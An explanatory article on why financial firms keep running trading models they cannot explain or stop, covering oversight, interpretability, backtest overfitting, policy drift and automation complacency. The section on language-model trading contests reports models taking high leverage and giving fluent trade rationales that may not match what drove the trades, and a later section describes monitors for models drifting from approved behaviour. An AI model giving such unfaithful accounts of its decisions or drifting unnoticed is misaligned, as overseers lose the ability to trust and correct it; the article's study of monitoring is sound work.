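# Loss of control over trading models: why firms keep running systems they cannot explain or switch off

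## Trading models and what it means to control one

A trading model is a quantitative system that forecasts prices, chooses positions, measures risk or places orders in a financial market. Banks, hedge funds and specialised trading firms run them. *Algorithmic Trading Review*, a survey that came out of research at University College London, attributed more than 73% of US share trading volume in 2011 to algorithms. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, describes professional trading without algorithms as the exception.

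Some firms have kept a trading model running after the people responsible for it could no longer explain its trades, or could no longer stop it without a loss too large for the firm to bear. How this happens depends on what the models do and who watches them.

### One trade through four jobs

*Inside the Black Box* (Narang, 2009) divides a trading system into five models, a scheme that *Algorithmic Trading Review* also uses. An "alpha" model forecasts prices, a risk model estimates how much the firm could lose, and a cost model estimates what trading will cost. A portfolio construction model uses these three outputs to set the firm's positions, and an execution model places the orders. Treating cost estimation as part of choosing positions leaves four jobs, and a single trade passes through all of them.

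A trading model starts with a forecast. The worked example in *Algorithmic Trading Review* is a momentum strategy, which buys shares that have been rising in the expectation that they will rise further. The model compares the current price with the average of the last 60 minutes. If a share trades at $50.40 and its average is $50.00, the model issues a buy signal. This forecast gives the direction of the price move but not its size, and it doesn't explain why the share is rising. Other forecasting models are far more elaborate, and how they were developed affects how easily a firm can explain their trades. Some start from a researcher's hypothesis about how prices behave. Others come from an algorithm that searches the data for patterns without any prior hypothesis, so nobody had a reason for the trade before the algorithm found the pattern.

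Suppose the model has issued buy signals for twenty shares. The risk model then estimates how they move together, which *Simple Portfolios that Deliver Consistent Decent Returns* (2026) describes with a single covariance matrix, Σ = Cov(r), where r is the assets' returns. Suppose the fund puts half its money in each of two shares, and each share has a daily standard deviation of 2%. If the two always move together, the portfolio's standard deviation is also 2%; if they move independently, it is about 1.4%. So if most of the twenty shares are oil producers, which tend to move together, holding all twenty protects the fund much less than holding twenty shares that move independently.

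The model then has to choose its positions, which *Simple Portfolios that Deliver Consistent Decent Returns* treats as maximising return minus risk minus cost, subject to trading limits. The crudest solution is to put equal amounts in every share with a signal. With $10 million and twenty signals, that means $500,000 in each, or about 9,900 shares at $50.40. An optimiser would put less money into oil shares than this equal split does.

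The execution model has to buy those 9,900 shares without pushing the price up. It picks the exchange, spreads the purchase over time and chooses the type of order. A market order trades at once at the going price, while a limit order trades only at a stated price or better. If the fund pays $50.43 on average, execution has cost it 3 cents a share, or roughly $300 in all. The model later sells when its signal reverses or a maximum holding time runs out.

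All of this can happen without a person's approval, though the survey reports that humans mostly supervise the later stages. Newer systems have not changed that division much. *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed trading systems that use language models to plan, call other software and revise their own work. It found most of the activity in forecasting, while the evidence on order placement came largely from historical replays and dry runs.

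Outside this sequence, the risk department also uses a risk model to tell managers how much the whole firm might lose, and a low estimate lets the desk hold larger positions. A risk model can therefore determine a firm's positions without sending an order. If the desk and the risk department rely on the same wrong assumption about those oil shares, the department's check won't catch the error.

### Position, leverage, drawdown and risk limit

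A hypothetical fund has $100 million of its investors' capital, borrows $300 million and buys $400 million of shares. Those shares are its position. A position is what a fund holds or owes in a market at a given moment, so the fund gains or loses money on it when prices move. Leverage is the ratio of a fund's positions to its own capital, which here is 4.

The shares rise by 5%, which takes the position to $420 million. The debt is still $300 million, so the fund's capital grows by 20% to $120 million. Then the shares fall by 10%. The position drops to $378 million and the capital to $78 million. The drawdown, the fall in a strategy's value from its last peak, is $42 million out of $120 million, or 35%.

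Leverage has meanwhile risen from 3.5 at the peak to about 4.8, although the fund has not traded. Suppose the fund has a risk limit of 4.5 on leverage. A risk limit is a ceiling on a position or a risk measure, and a breach should trigger a reduction or a review. To get back to 4.5, the fund must sell $27 million of shares straight after a fall, at whatever price buyers will pay. If its selling pushes the price down further, its capital shrinks again and $27 million is no longer enough. Alternatively, the fund could raise the limit.

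### The lines of oversight

Large firms divide the job of monitoring models among several groups, an arrangement the industry calls the three lines of defence. *Nine Challenges in Modern Algorithmic Trading and Controls* (Shen, 2021) lists these lines as the trading desk, risk management, and independent audit.

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, or PRA (2018), sets out who is responsible for what at the firms it supervises. Every algorithm needs a named owner on the trading desk who answers for its use and performance. Risk management is separate from the desk and must have the authority to challenge and ultimately restrict algorithmic trading. The people who test an algorithm must not have helped write it. Compliance staff answer for the rules, internal audit includes algorithmic trading in its audit plan, and the board or its risk committee approves the overall framework.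 The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), the EU's rulebook for firms that trade by algorithm, sets a procedure for validation, the periodic check that a model still does its job. Risk management writes a validation report every year, internal audit examines it and senior management approves it.

Even one small control can involve a lot of work. In a hypothetical example from Shen, a rule that rejects any order above $128 million takes two lines of code. But somebody chose the figure, somebody else should have approved it, and the reasons ought to be on file. The firm also needs to know who can overwrite the number and what happens when a client has a good reason to exceed it.

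The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that all ten trading firms it examined had adequate controls on orders before they left the firm, and that most understood their obligations. But some firms had not clearly defined or written down who was responsible for those controls, and at some the compliance staff knew too little about the technology to challenge the traders. The review gives no counts, so it is unclear how common these gaps are, but they point to a weakness in the design of oversight. The EU rules require compliance staff to have only "a general understanding" of the algorithms, plus continuous contact with people who know them in detail, so they learn about a model largely from those who built or run it.

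The rules also scale with firm size, and the EU requires the validation report to be audited only where the firm has an internal audit function. In a small hedge fund, the founder, the model's author and the head of risk may be the same person.

### Three separate abilities

Controlling a trading model means being able to explain or predict what it does, notice when it departs from what its owners intended, and stop it at a bearable cost.

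A trading model can be partly explained. A researcher may know why momentum should be profitable but not why the model bought a particular share at 10:42. A programmer may be able to trace that order through the code line by line without knowing why the pattern makes money. Predicting what the model will do requires less understanding than either. A firm can often find out what the model would sell if the oil price fell 10% tomorrow by running it on simulated prices, without knowing how it works.

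A firm needs a record of what an algorithm is meant to do to tell whether an odd trade departs from that intention. Many of the firms in the FCA review kept an inventory that described each algorithm's intended behaviour.

Stopping a trading model involves two operations that are easily confused, cancelling the firm's unexecuted orders and closing the positions it already holds. The kill function in the European Commission's regulation does only the first. Closing positions requires more trading, at prices that the firm's own selling helps to set. Cancelling orders can also do harm, for instance when a model has bought shares but not yet made the offsetting sale. The PRA therefore wants firms to plan for malfunctions that stop trading as well as those in which it continues "in an uncontrolled way". Whether a firm can bear a cost depends on its resources. A large bank can easily absorb a $5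 million loss that would wipe out a fund with $4 million.

A firm can have any one of these abilities without the other two. For example, a fund might give a neural network $10 million to spread over 200 of the most heavily traded US shares, with $50,000 in each. Nobody can explain why the network chose its holdings, and because nobody wrote down what it should hold, nobody could tell a malfunction from a clever trade. But the fund can sell all the shares within minutes, at a cost of a few thousand dollars.

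Another fund owns $600 million of one company's bonds because they yield more than nearly identical bonds, and the gap should close. The model is simple enough to write on an index card. But only $10 million of these bonds trade on a normal day, so if the fund limits its sales to a fifth of that volume, it needs 300 trading days, more than a year, to sell them all. Because its accounts show holdings only at the end of the month, the fund would also find out weeks late if the model had bought more than planned. Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998, held similar trades on a much larger scale.

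A firm may have excellent alarms but no other control over its trading model. For example, its screens might show at ten in the morning that a model meant to balance bets on rising and falling prices has tilted $80 million towards rising ones, all in thinly traded small companies. The staff don't know what the model has responded to, and they can't sell $80 million of such shares by lunchtime.

A firm has lost control of a trading model when the model still determines its positions but the firm can no longer explain, check or stop it at a cost it can bear. Losing any one of these abilities is enough, but the danger depends heavily on which one is missing. The neural network can lose at most $10 million, while the bond fund could fail even though everyone at the fund understands its model.

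### Ordinary losses, rogue traders and software faults

Losing money is not evidence that a firm has lost control of a trading model. A model with a 55% chance of winning each bet will lose money over 100 bets about 13% of the time, if the bets are independent, equal in size and at even odds. A firm that knew those odds, watched the bets and could have stopped betting at any point was in control throughout. A firm can also lose control of a model that is making money.

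A rogue trader is a different problem because a person deceives the firm about what it holds. The European Commission's regulation separates trading desks from risk control and compliance so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trades. When a model is out of control, its trades are usually recorded openly in the firm's books. The two problems can overlap, for example when an employee secretly changes a model's settings.

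Loss of control is a condition of the firm, and a software fault can occur without it. If a program sends a thousand wrong orders, but an alarm sounds and the desk shuts it down within a second, the firm has kept control. If the staff cannot work out which program is sending the orders, the firm has lost control.

### Whether simple software counts as a model

US bank supervisors define a model more narrowly. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other federal agencies, defines it as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes deterministic software, which follows fixed rules, if no such theory underlies its design or use. This exclusion is reasonable for guidance about decisions that go wrong because someone relied on a bad estimate,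 since a program that only forwards orders by fixed rules makes no estimates.

Excluding deterministic software does not work when the concern is control over positions, because such software has produced some of the fastest losses on record, including the $440 million that Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost on 1 August 2012. Deterministic software can also behave in ways that nobody can predict. Shen describes how programmers leave and the intentions behind their code get lost, while faults sit in branches of the program that no test has reached.

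ESMA's definition instead covers any computerised set of rules that determines the timing, price, quantity or another parameter of an order. This includes the fixed-rule software. It excludes a model that only advises a trader who then deals by hand and, by the same logic, a risk model that only reports to managers, though the US definition can cover both. Firms have got into trouble both with systems that ESMA's definition covers and with systems it leaves out, so the term "trading model" has to include any system that makes forecasts, chooses trades, measures risk or places orders, however simple its code.

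### Why firms continue

The hypothetical fund with $78 million left has breached its leverage limit. Suppose its managers raise the limit to 5 and let the model run. An outsider who saw only that decision could not tell why they made it. The managers may have misjudged the model because of its past profits. They may stand to earn a bonus if prices recover and nothing if they sell in an orderly way. Selling may cost more than they can expect to lose by holding. Or they may be right, because the strategy is sound and a 35% drawdown is no more than a fund with this much leverage should expect.

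Managers may keep running models they cannot explain or stop because they misjudge the situation, because they are paid to, because stopping would cost more, or because continuing is the right decision. More than one of these reasons can apply in the same firm at once. Telling them apart requires knowing what the managers knew at the time, how they were paid, and what an exit would have cost then. The size of the eventual loss is a poor guide because the managers could not have known it.

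## Running a model on its track record instead of an explanation

A firm that cannot explain a trading model still has to decide how much money to give it. It usually bases this on the model's track record, which includes its profits in live trading and its earlier results in a backtest, a simulation of how the model would have traded on past prices. Whether this is sensible depends on what the firm cannot explain about the model and on how much a run of profits can prove.

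### What the firm cannot explain

Suppose a forecasting model buys shares in a small steelmaker. The people responsible for it may not know the economic reason for the signal, that is, who keeps losing money on the other side of such trades and why. They may not know which inputs made the model pick this steelmaker over its competitors. Or they may be unable to predict what the model will do in new conditions, such as a week-long halt in trading steel shares.

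Older financial models usually came with an economic reason, though often an unrealistic one. Svetlova and Arnoldi (2026), in *The end of theory?*, give the example of Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory. Investors may never compute a covariance, but the theory still offers a mechanism, which is that diversification reduces risk. Machine learning fits a flexible model to data and can work without any mechanism. Svetlova and Arnoldi interviewed 22 people from across finance, including investment, lending and central banking. One, a computer scientist who had never studied finance, developed AI systems at a large investment bank and knew of no role for financial theory in his work. At one bank, the AI developers worked in a separate unit from the traditional quantitative analysts, who had little insight into the machine learning systems.

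Machine learning also makes individual trades harder to explain. A momentum rule compares two numbers, and anyone can redo the comparison. A deep neural network passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic, using thousands or millions of numerical weights fitted to the data, so retracing the steps gives no reason for the trade.

New conditions are a problem because a flexible model fits its training data closely, and nothing constrains its behaviour outside that data. Cohen, Snow and Szpruch (2021), in *Black-box model risk in finance*, point out that markets usually offer only one history to learn from, and crises make up a small part of it. A model that minimises its average error over that history can do well in calm markets and badly in turbulent ones. Their paper deals with options, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, but the same problem affects any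 model that learns from past prices.

Some neural networks' outputs can be explained. Cohen and colleagues distinguish networks that replace a hand-built model from networks that only speed one up. A bank that trains a network to reproduce the Black–Scholes formula, the classic formula for option prices, can explain the prices by the formula and check the network against it.

### What interpretability methods recover

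Firms try to close these gaps with interpretability methods, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. One popular method, the Shapley value, divides a single forecast among its inputs. Suppose the model uses the recent price trend and the trading volume to forecast that the steelmaker's shares will rise by 0.6%. It would forecast a rise of 0.2% with the trend alone, and no change with the volume alone or with neither input. The trend adds 0.2 percentage points when it is added first and 0.6 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. The volume adds nothing when it is added first and 0.4 when it is added second, which averages to 0.2, and the two values add up to the forecast.

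The desk learns from this that the trend mattered twice as much as the volume. The two values alone do not show that volume matters only in combination with a trend, or why either should predict a steelmaker's share price. LIME, another common method, fits a simple model to the complicated one near a single forecast, so its explanation may not hold for a different share or week.

Knowing which input affected a decision may not reveal how it did so. One of Svetlova and Arnoldi's interviewees described credit models that list "length of employment" as a factor in rejecting a loan. The applicant cannot tell whether they had been in the job for too short a time, which might suggest a risk of dismissal, or too long, which might suggest poor prospects of a raise. Several interviewees believed that using tools to identify such factors had dealt with explainability. Svetlova and Arnoldi disagree,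 because the tools report correlations between inputs and outputs without identifying causes.

These methods partly explain a single trade but don't give an economic reason for it. They are also little help in judging how the model will behave in new conditions. Running the model on simulated prices is more useful for that, but a simulation covers only the conditions that somebody thought of.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms conducted with the FCA, reports that 34% of the firms using or planning to use AI said they completely understood the AI technology they used, and 46% said they understood it only partially. Of the firms already using AI, 81% applied some interpretability method. These percentages imply that at least 35 or so firms had such a method and still did not claim to understand their systems completely.

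The survey is weak evidence about trading, however. It covered every use of AI, from fraud detection to office software, and 87 of the 118 respondents were banks or insurers. The Bank attributed the lack of understanding largely to software from outside suppliers, but many trading firms write their own models.

The next edition, published in October 2026, had separate questions on in-house and third-party systems. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems built in-house, but only 24% did so for third-party systems. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), a legal briefing, adds that 196 firms responded but most of the detailed findings rest on 105 of them. The respondents and the scope of the questions had also changed since 2024, so the 77%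 does not show that understanding has improved.

### The argument for trading without an explanation

Renaissance Technologies, the US hedge fund firm that the mathematician Jim Simons founded, is the best-known user of unexplained signals. According to Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, by the late 1990s its researchers could not fully explain more than half of the signals they were finding, but traded on them anyway if the statistics were strong enough. AQR, a large US quantitative manager, long preferred strategies with an economic rationale, and kept to them through heavy losses between 2018 and 2020. In 2025 its co-founder Cliff Asness said the firm had handed more of its trading decisions to machine learning.

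People who trade this way argue that having a reason for a pattern proves little, because anybody can invent one after finding the pattern. They also argue that signals with an obvious reason attract competitors who trade the profit away, so most of the signals left are hard to explain. They consider results on data the model has not seen better evidence than a plausible story. They conclude that a firm should trade any signal that passes strict enough statistical tests, whether or not anyone can say why it works.

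The interviews support the claim about invented reasons. One person told Svetlova and Arnoldi that people can draw whatever economic story they like from a data-driven analysis, and another had watched professionals construct explanations for correlations that baffled them. But a firm can test a reason, even one it thought of afterwards, and a reason that passes deserves some weight. If the steelmaker's shares rebound because index funds have to sell them at the end of each month, the effect should be weaker in shares that aren't in any index.

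There is also evidence that competition erodes signals. In 2016 the finance researchers David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff studied 97 published predictors of share returns. Compared with their returns in the original data, the predictors earned 26% less between the end of that data and publication, and 58% less after publication. Overfitting could explain the first drop, but the further drop suggests that investors read the research and traded on it.

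But that finding is about publication, and a firm can keep a signal secret even if the reason for it is simple. A lack of explanation also does not protect a signal from rivals. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, warn that funds may train similar models on the same public news and end up in the same trade without knowing it.

Unexplained models sometimes fail to beat simple ones, contrary to another of the defenders' assumptions. A bank that sells an option usually protects itself by trading the underlying share in an amount called the delta, which it can calculate from the Black–Scholes formula. Cohen and colleagues describe a test in which Johannes Ruf and Weiguan Wang used a fixed rule of 0.9 times the delta for options to buy and 1.1 times for options to sell. With daily adjustment, this rule beat 14 of 16 competing models, including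 all the neural networks trained on past examples. The test left out trading costs and is several years old, so it is weak evidence about today's best models. But running a simple rule alongside a complicated model costs almost nothing, and a firm that doesn't do so can't know what it gains by giving up an explanation.

### How much a record proves

The claim that results are better evidence than stories is the most important part of the argument, and it depends on how many results there are. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns, usually per year. A strategy that earns 10% a year above the risk-free rate with a standard deviation of 10% has a Sharpe ratio of 1. To judge whether luck could have produced such a record, statisticians divide the average return by its standard error, which gives the t-statistic.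 The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of years, so:

t ≈ Sharpe ratio × √years

The usual threshold is a t-statistic of 2, which a strategy with no skill reaches about 2% of the time. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs four years to reach it, and one with a ratio of 0.5 needs sixteen. A strategy that makes thousands of small, nearly independent bets can have a far higher ratio, and at a ratio of 5 it needs only two months. The case for trusting the record is therefore much stronger for a firm that trades every few seconds than for a fund that changes its positions once a month.

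These figures assume that the firm tested only one strategy. A researcher with a fast computer can test 100 in a morning. If none of the 100 has any skill and their results are independent, the chance that at least one reaches a t-statistic of 2 is about 90%, and the highest t-statistic will be about 2.5 on average. On five years of data, 2.5 corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 1.1, so the backtest looks impressive even though the strategy's expected return is zero.

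This is backtest overfitting, the selection of a strategy because it fits accidents in the past data. A researcher who tests 100 strategies has to raise the threshold to about 3.5 to be as strict as with one. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 then needs twelve years to reach it. If the 100 are variants of one idea, their results will be similar and the correction can be smaller. With machine learning, the right correction is hard to determine, because the algorithm tries huge numbers of combinations while it trains and nobody knows how many independent tests they amount to.

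The usual remedy is to choose the strategy on one part of the data and test it on the rest. If the researcher holds back the last two years, the best of the 100 worthless strategies has only a 2% chance of passing. But a genuine strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 passes only 28% of the time, because two years is too short to distinguish it from luck. If the researcher discards it and tries the next strategy on the same two years, they begin to overfit those as well. Data from earlier decades would help only if markets still worked the same way. One of Svetlova and Arnoldi's interviewees said that finance often has just a few hundred relevant observations, which makes it easy to overestimate what a statistical test can detect.

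Even a firm that tested only one strategy can be badly misled by its track record if the strategy's losses are rare and large. For example, a strategy might gain 1% in most months but have a 2% chance each month of losing 60%. Its average monthly return is 0.98 × 1% − 0.02 × 60%, or −0.22%. Yet it has a 48% chance (0.98 to the power of 36) of going 36 months without a loss. The firm would then see a three-year gain of 43%, with zero measured volatility and an infinite Sharpe ratio. The chance of no loss in ten years is still about 9%.

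The loss isn't in the same 36 months, so more statistics on them would not help the firm foresee it, but knowing how the strategy makes its money would. If it earns 1% a month by selling insurance against a market crash, anyone who knows this will ask what a crash would cost. The firm could also find out by running the model on prices from October 1987, without knowing why buyers overpay for the insurance. For a strategy like this, a forecast of its behaviour in new conditions is more useful than an economic reason for its profits or an explanation of single trades.

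### When a losing model is probably sound

Firms also have reason to keep running a model that is losing money, because a short losing record is weak evidence that the model is bad. The strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 loses money in about 16% of years if its returns follow a normal distribution. Over ten years, it has an 82% chance of at least one losing year, so a firm that shut down every model after a losing year would shut down most of its good ones within that time.

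Suppose this model, with an expected return of 10% a year above the risk-free rate and a volatility of 10%, loses 10% in a year. A sound model does that badly or worse only about one year in 44, but the chance that this model has broken also depends on how likely it was to be sound before the loss.

Suppose the firm was 90% confident in the model beforehand, and that a broken model has the same volatility but returns zero on average. A 10% loss is two standard deviations below the sound model's average and one below the broken model's. Under a normal distribution, this makes the loss about 4.5 times as likely if the model is broken. Dividing the original 9 to 1 odds in favour of a sound model by 4.5 leaves 2 to 1, so the model is still about 67% likely to be sound, and its expected return for the next year is 6.7%. Keeping it running is the better bet, and another loss the following year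 would not make that decision wrong.

The result depends most on the initial 90% confidence that the model is sound. If the model was chosen as the best of many backtests and deserved only 50% confidence, the probability that it is sound falls to 18%. The result also assumes that a broken model is harmless. If a broken model loses 10% a year on average, the probability that this one is sound is 55% and the expected return is only about 1%, which trading costs could easily consume. The calculation leaves out rare disasters like those the insurance seller faces, and it assumes that the firm can afford to be wrong, which a fund with heavy borrowing often can't. A second loss of 10% would lower the probability that the model is sound from 67% to 31%.

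Many firms prefer a fixed rule and switch a model off when its drawdown reaches some figure. How well this works depends heavily on the figure. If returns follow a random walk and the firm keeps its positions the same size, the sound model takes 2.2 years on average to fall 10% of its starting capital below its peak, and a worthless model takes one year. A 10% limit would remove both fairly soon. With a 20% limit, the averages are about 25 years for the sound model and four years for the worthless one. The wider limit separates them much better, but the firm has to lose 20% to find out that a model is worthless.

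A firm with an economic explanation for a model's profits can tell sooner whether the model has stopped working. If it believes the model profits from index funds' sales at the end of the month, it can check whether the funds still sell then. If they have stopped, it can switch the model off before losing much money, and if they haven't, it has grounds to keep the model running through a bad year. A firm without an explanation has to judge the model mostly by its profits, which are noisier evidence.

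### Trading contests between language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are even harder to judge by a backtest. If a model's training text runs up to 2026, it covers what happened to share prices in March 2020, so simulated trades in that month don't show whether the model can trade well. Several companies and hobbyists have therefore let language models trade in live markets. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* described the results of one of these trials, a contest called Alpha Arena run by the start-up Nof1.

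Nof1 gave eight AI systems $10,000 each to trade US technology shares for two weeks, and did this four times under different conditions. Together the systems lost about a third of their money, and only six of the 32 results showed a profit. In the round where the systems were shown how their rivals were doing, xAI's Grok 4.20 achieved the best result of all with 158 trades, while Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418 trades under the same instructions.

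The contest is close to worthless as a measure of skill. Over two weeks, even a trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1 can expect a t-statistic of only 0.2, and picking the best of a group further overstates the winner's skill. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 such contests. Each had at least one profitable model, as luck alone would tend to produce, but the median model made money in only two. That fits the view of Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, that the models trade too often and misjudge the size of their positions, though most of the contests were too short to show whether the losses would last. Azhang also thinks a language model needs much more supporting software and data to have a chance, and the next round of Alpha Arena will supply some of it.

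The differences in behaviour are better evidence than the profits, because it doesn't take years of data to see that one system traded nine times as often as another. According to Azhang, Anthropic's Claude mostly bet on rising prices in the latest round, Google's Gemini was willing to bet on falling ones, and Qwen readily took on high leverage. These differences suggest that a firm's written instructions leave much of its model's behaviour open, including how much the firm could lose. A language model can also write a fluent reason for each trade, but that reason is another output of the same system and may not match what led to the trade.

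Few firms seem ready to let such systems trade alone. Lewis Silkin reports that in the 2026 UK survey, fewer than 10% of respondents expected AI agents to carry out high-impact actions such as executing trades, even counting planned deployments.

### Models that change after approval

A track record is evidence about a model only if the model that produced it is the one now trading. Many machine learning models are retrained at regular intervals on fresh data, and some keep learning as they trade. Aldridge and Krawciw imagine a hedge fund whose news-reading model has run for eighteen months with a Sharpe ratio above 2. The fund retrains it every month, using a language model from an outside supplier. The fund has therefore replaced the version it first approved with many later ones, and the supplier may have changed the language model without triggering an alert at the fund.

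Aldridge and Krawciw argue that periodic validation fails for models that change between reviews. The practice, which goes back to guidance that US bank supervisors issued in 2011 and revised in April 2026, assumes that a model behaves consistently from one review to the next. A model that retrains every month can change a dozen times between the annual validation reports that EU rules require. Each change may be small, and the model's orders may stay within every limit. Aldridge and Krawciw call this gradual departure from the approved behaviour "policy drift", where a policy is the rule that turns a model's inputs into decisions.

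In a simulated example, a model chooses the size of its trades over 500 periods. At first it reduces its trade size by 0.2 for each unit of extra trading cost. After 300 periods the reduction jumps to 1.2, a much stronger reaction than anyone approved. The model still stays within its position limit of 1.5. Its profits need not fall, and may even rise by its own measure of success, so neither the limit nor the track record reveals the change.

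To detect it, Aldridge and Krawciw calculate how much worse the model would do, by its own objective, if it had to act on the average cost instead of the actual one. For a rule that responds linearly to costs, this quantity is minus half the covariance between costs and trade sizes. In the example, the variance of the costs is 1, so the quantity starts at ½ × 0.2 × 1 = 0.10. After the change it rises to 0.53. It would be 0.60 without the position limit, which cuts off some of the model's responses.

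A firm that has only a record of past costs and trades can estimate this quantity roughly. In the simulation, the alarm then came 55 periods after the change. When the firm could also rerun the model with different costs, holding everything else the same, the alarm came after 7 periods. Neither method requires knowledge of the model's internal workings, and neither raised a false alarm in the 100 periods that Aldridge and Krawciw set aside to check for them.

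The simulation shows that a position limit can miss drift and that a firm could catch it, but it doesn't show how often real trading models drift. The monitor measures only how decisions respond to costs, so it might miss other changes in a model. It also compares the model's current behaviour with its approved behaviour, so it offers no protection if the approved version was already overfitted.

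Firms also have simpler tools, such as statistical tests that compare the data a model now receives with the data it learned from. One of Svetlova and Arnoldi's interviewees said that drift is sometimes obvious but can happen very fast, and that it is often difficult to step in early enough. Staff then have to rely partly on experience. The 2026 UK survey suggests that many firms put more effort into approving AI systems than into monitoring them afterwards. Lewis Silkin reports that human approval and review before deployment were common, while continuous monitoring and periodic review were much less so. Approval can itself discourage further checks. A developer of AI trading software told Svetlova and Arnoldi, somewhat sarcastically, that compliance with the regulations would often be all the excuse traders needed to rely heavily on a system's output.

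## Automation complacency: why people stop checking a system that is usually right

Automation complacency occurs when people check an automated system less after finding it reliable. Psychologists have studied it mostly in simulated cockpits. The supervisor of a trading model must keep watching it after the firm approves it, but finds less to correct the fewer faults it has. Like a pilot, the supervisor has other work to do and rarely sees a fault.

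A person shows automation bias when they follow an automated recommendation, or miss a problem that the system did not flag, instead of looking for evidence themselves. An example is a trader who buys what a model recommends although the news on the next screen contradicts it. A risk manager who no longer opens the daily position report because it has never shown anything odd is complacent. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish automation bias, which wrong advice exposes, from complacency, which missing advice exposes. In practice the two overlap, because someone who has stopped checking is likely to miss both kinds of failure.

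Neither term should cover justified trust. If a program has calculated 10,000 payments correctly and a mistake would cost $50, nobody should redo each one by hand. Trust is justified when the amount of checking fits the chance of a fault and the damage it would do. Complacency means checking less than that. It is a different problem when people know about a fault and leave it alone, as staff at the US hedge fund firm Two Sigma did for years.

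### From few faults to late detection

A trader who supervises an execution model that sells shares for clients might compare every order with the client's instructions in the first week. If the model makes no mistakes, the checks never change what she does. Clients also call her, and they complain if she doesn't answer, so she gradually gives them more of her attention. After a few months, she looks at the model only when an alarm sounds.

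By then she has also forgotten what a normal morning's orders look like and which screen lists the unexecuted ones. If the model starts selling the wrong share, she will probably notice late, perhaps from the profit figures, and will need more time to work out what is happening before she can stop it.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of skill in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they could not automate, including taking over when the system fails. Taking over is often the hardest part of the job, and the person who has to do it no longer practises. The first supervisors can draw on years of manual work, but their successors will never have done any. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most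 spending on training. She also pointed out that nobody can follow a computer's decisions in real time if it makes them faster than a person could. The supervisor of a model that sends hundreds of orders a second can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

*The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe, 2025) argues that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans. The paper is a commentary on earlier theories and findings. A supervisor does not need perfect attention, only enough to catch a fault before it becomes expensive, and experiments can test whether people manage that much.

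### Experiments on missed faults and wrong advice

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of automation complacency. Across two experiments, 40 people worked on a computer flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. In the first experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. The routine detected a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either 87.5% or 56.25%, and switched between these two rates every ten minutes for the others.

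Participants using an automated routine with constant reliability caught about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for those whose routine varied in reliability. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In the second experiment, monitoring was the only task, and participants detected failures very efficiently regardless of how reliable the routine was.

The effect therefore seems to require competing work but not high reliability. Even a routine that missed almost half the malfunctions left people inattentive if its performance was steady. The percentages do not apply to a trading desk, though. The simulation produced a fault every few minutes, while a trading system may run for months without one, and a trader has far more to lose than a laboratory volunteer.

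Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested automation bias in "Does automation bias decision-making?" (1999). They gave 80 students a flight simulation, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event. Students with the aid responded correctly to these events 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Failing to act because the system gave no prompt is called an omission error. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed it about 65% of the time. Following a wrong recommendation is called a commission error. These figures cover only the events on which the aid failed, so they do not show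 that the students would have done better without it overall.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found that both experts and beginners became complacent when manual tasks competed for their attention, and that simple practice did not remove this complacency. Automation bias also affected experts, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. Teams made the same errors as individuals. A trading firm therefore cannot rely on a veteran supervisor or a second reviewer to catch errors, particularly if both look at the same screen and each assumes that the other has checked.

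*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes periodically returning control to the operator as a well-established way to prevent complacency, and reproduces the effect in a computer simulation of the operator. A trading desk could have its traders execute some orders by hand every month and practise cancelling a live algorithm's orders. The manual orders might get worse prices, but the practice would also slow the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

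More recent experiments on people supervising AI come largely from medicine. In "Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians" (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases for half of the physicians. This group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the group given sound advice, although both groups had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Since both groups had advice, the trial does not show how either would have done without it.

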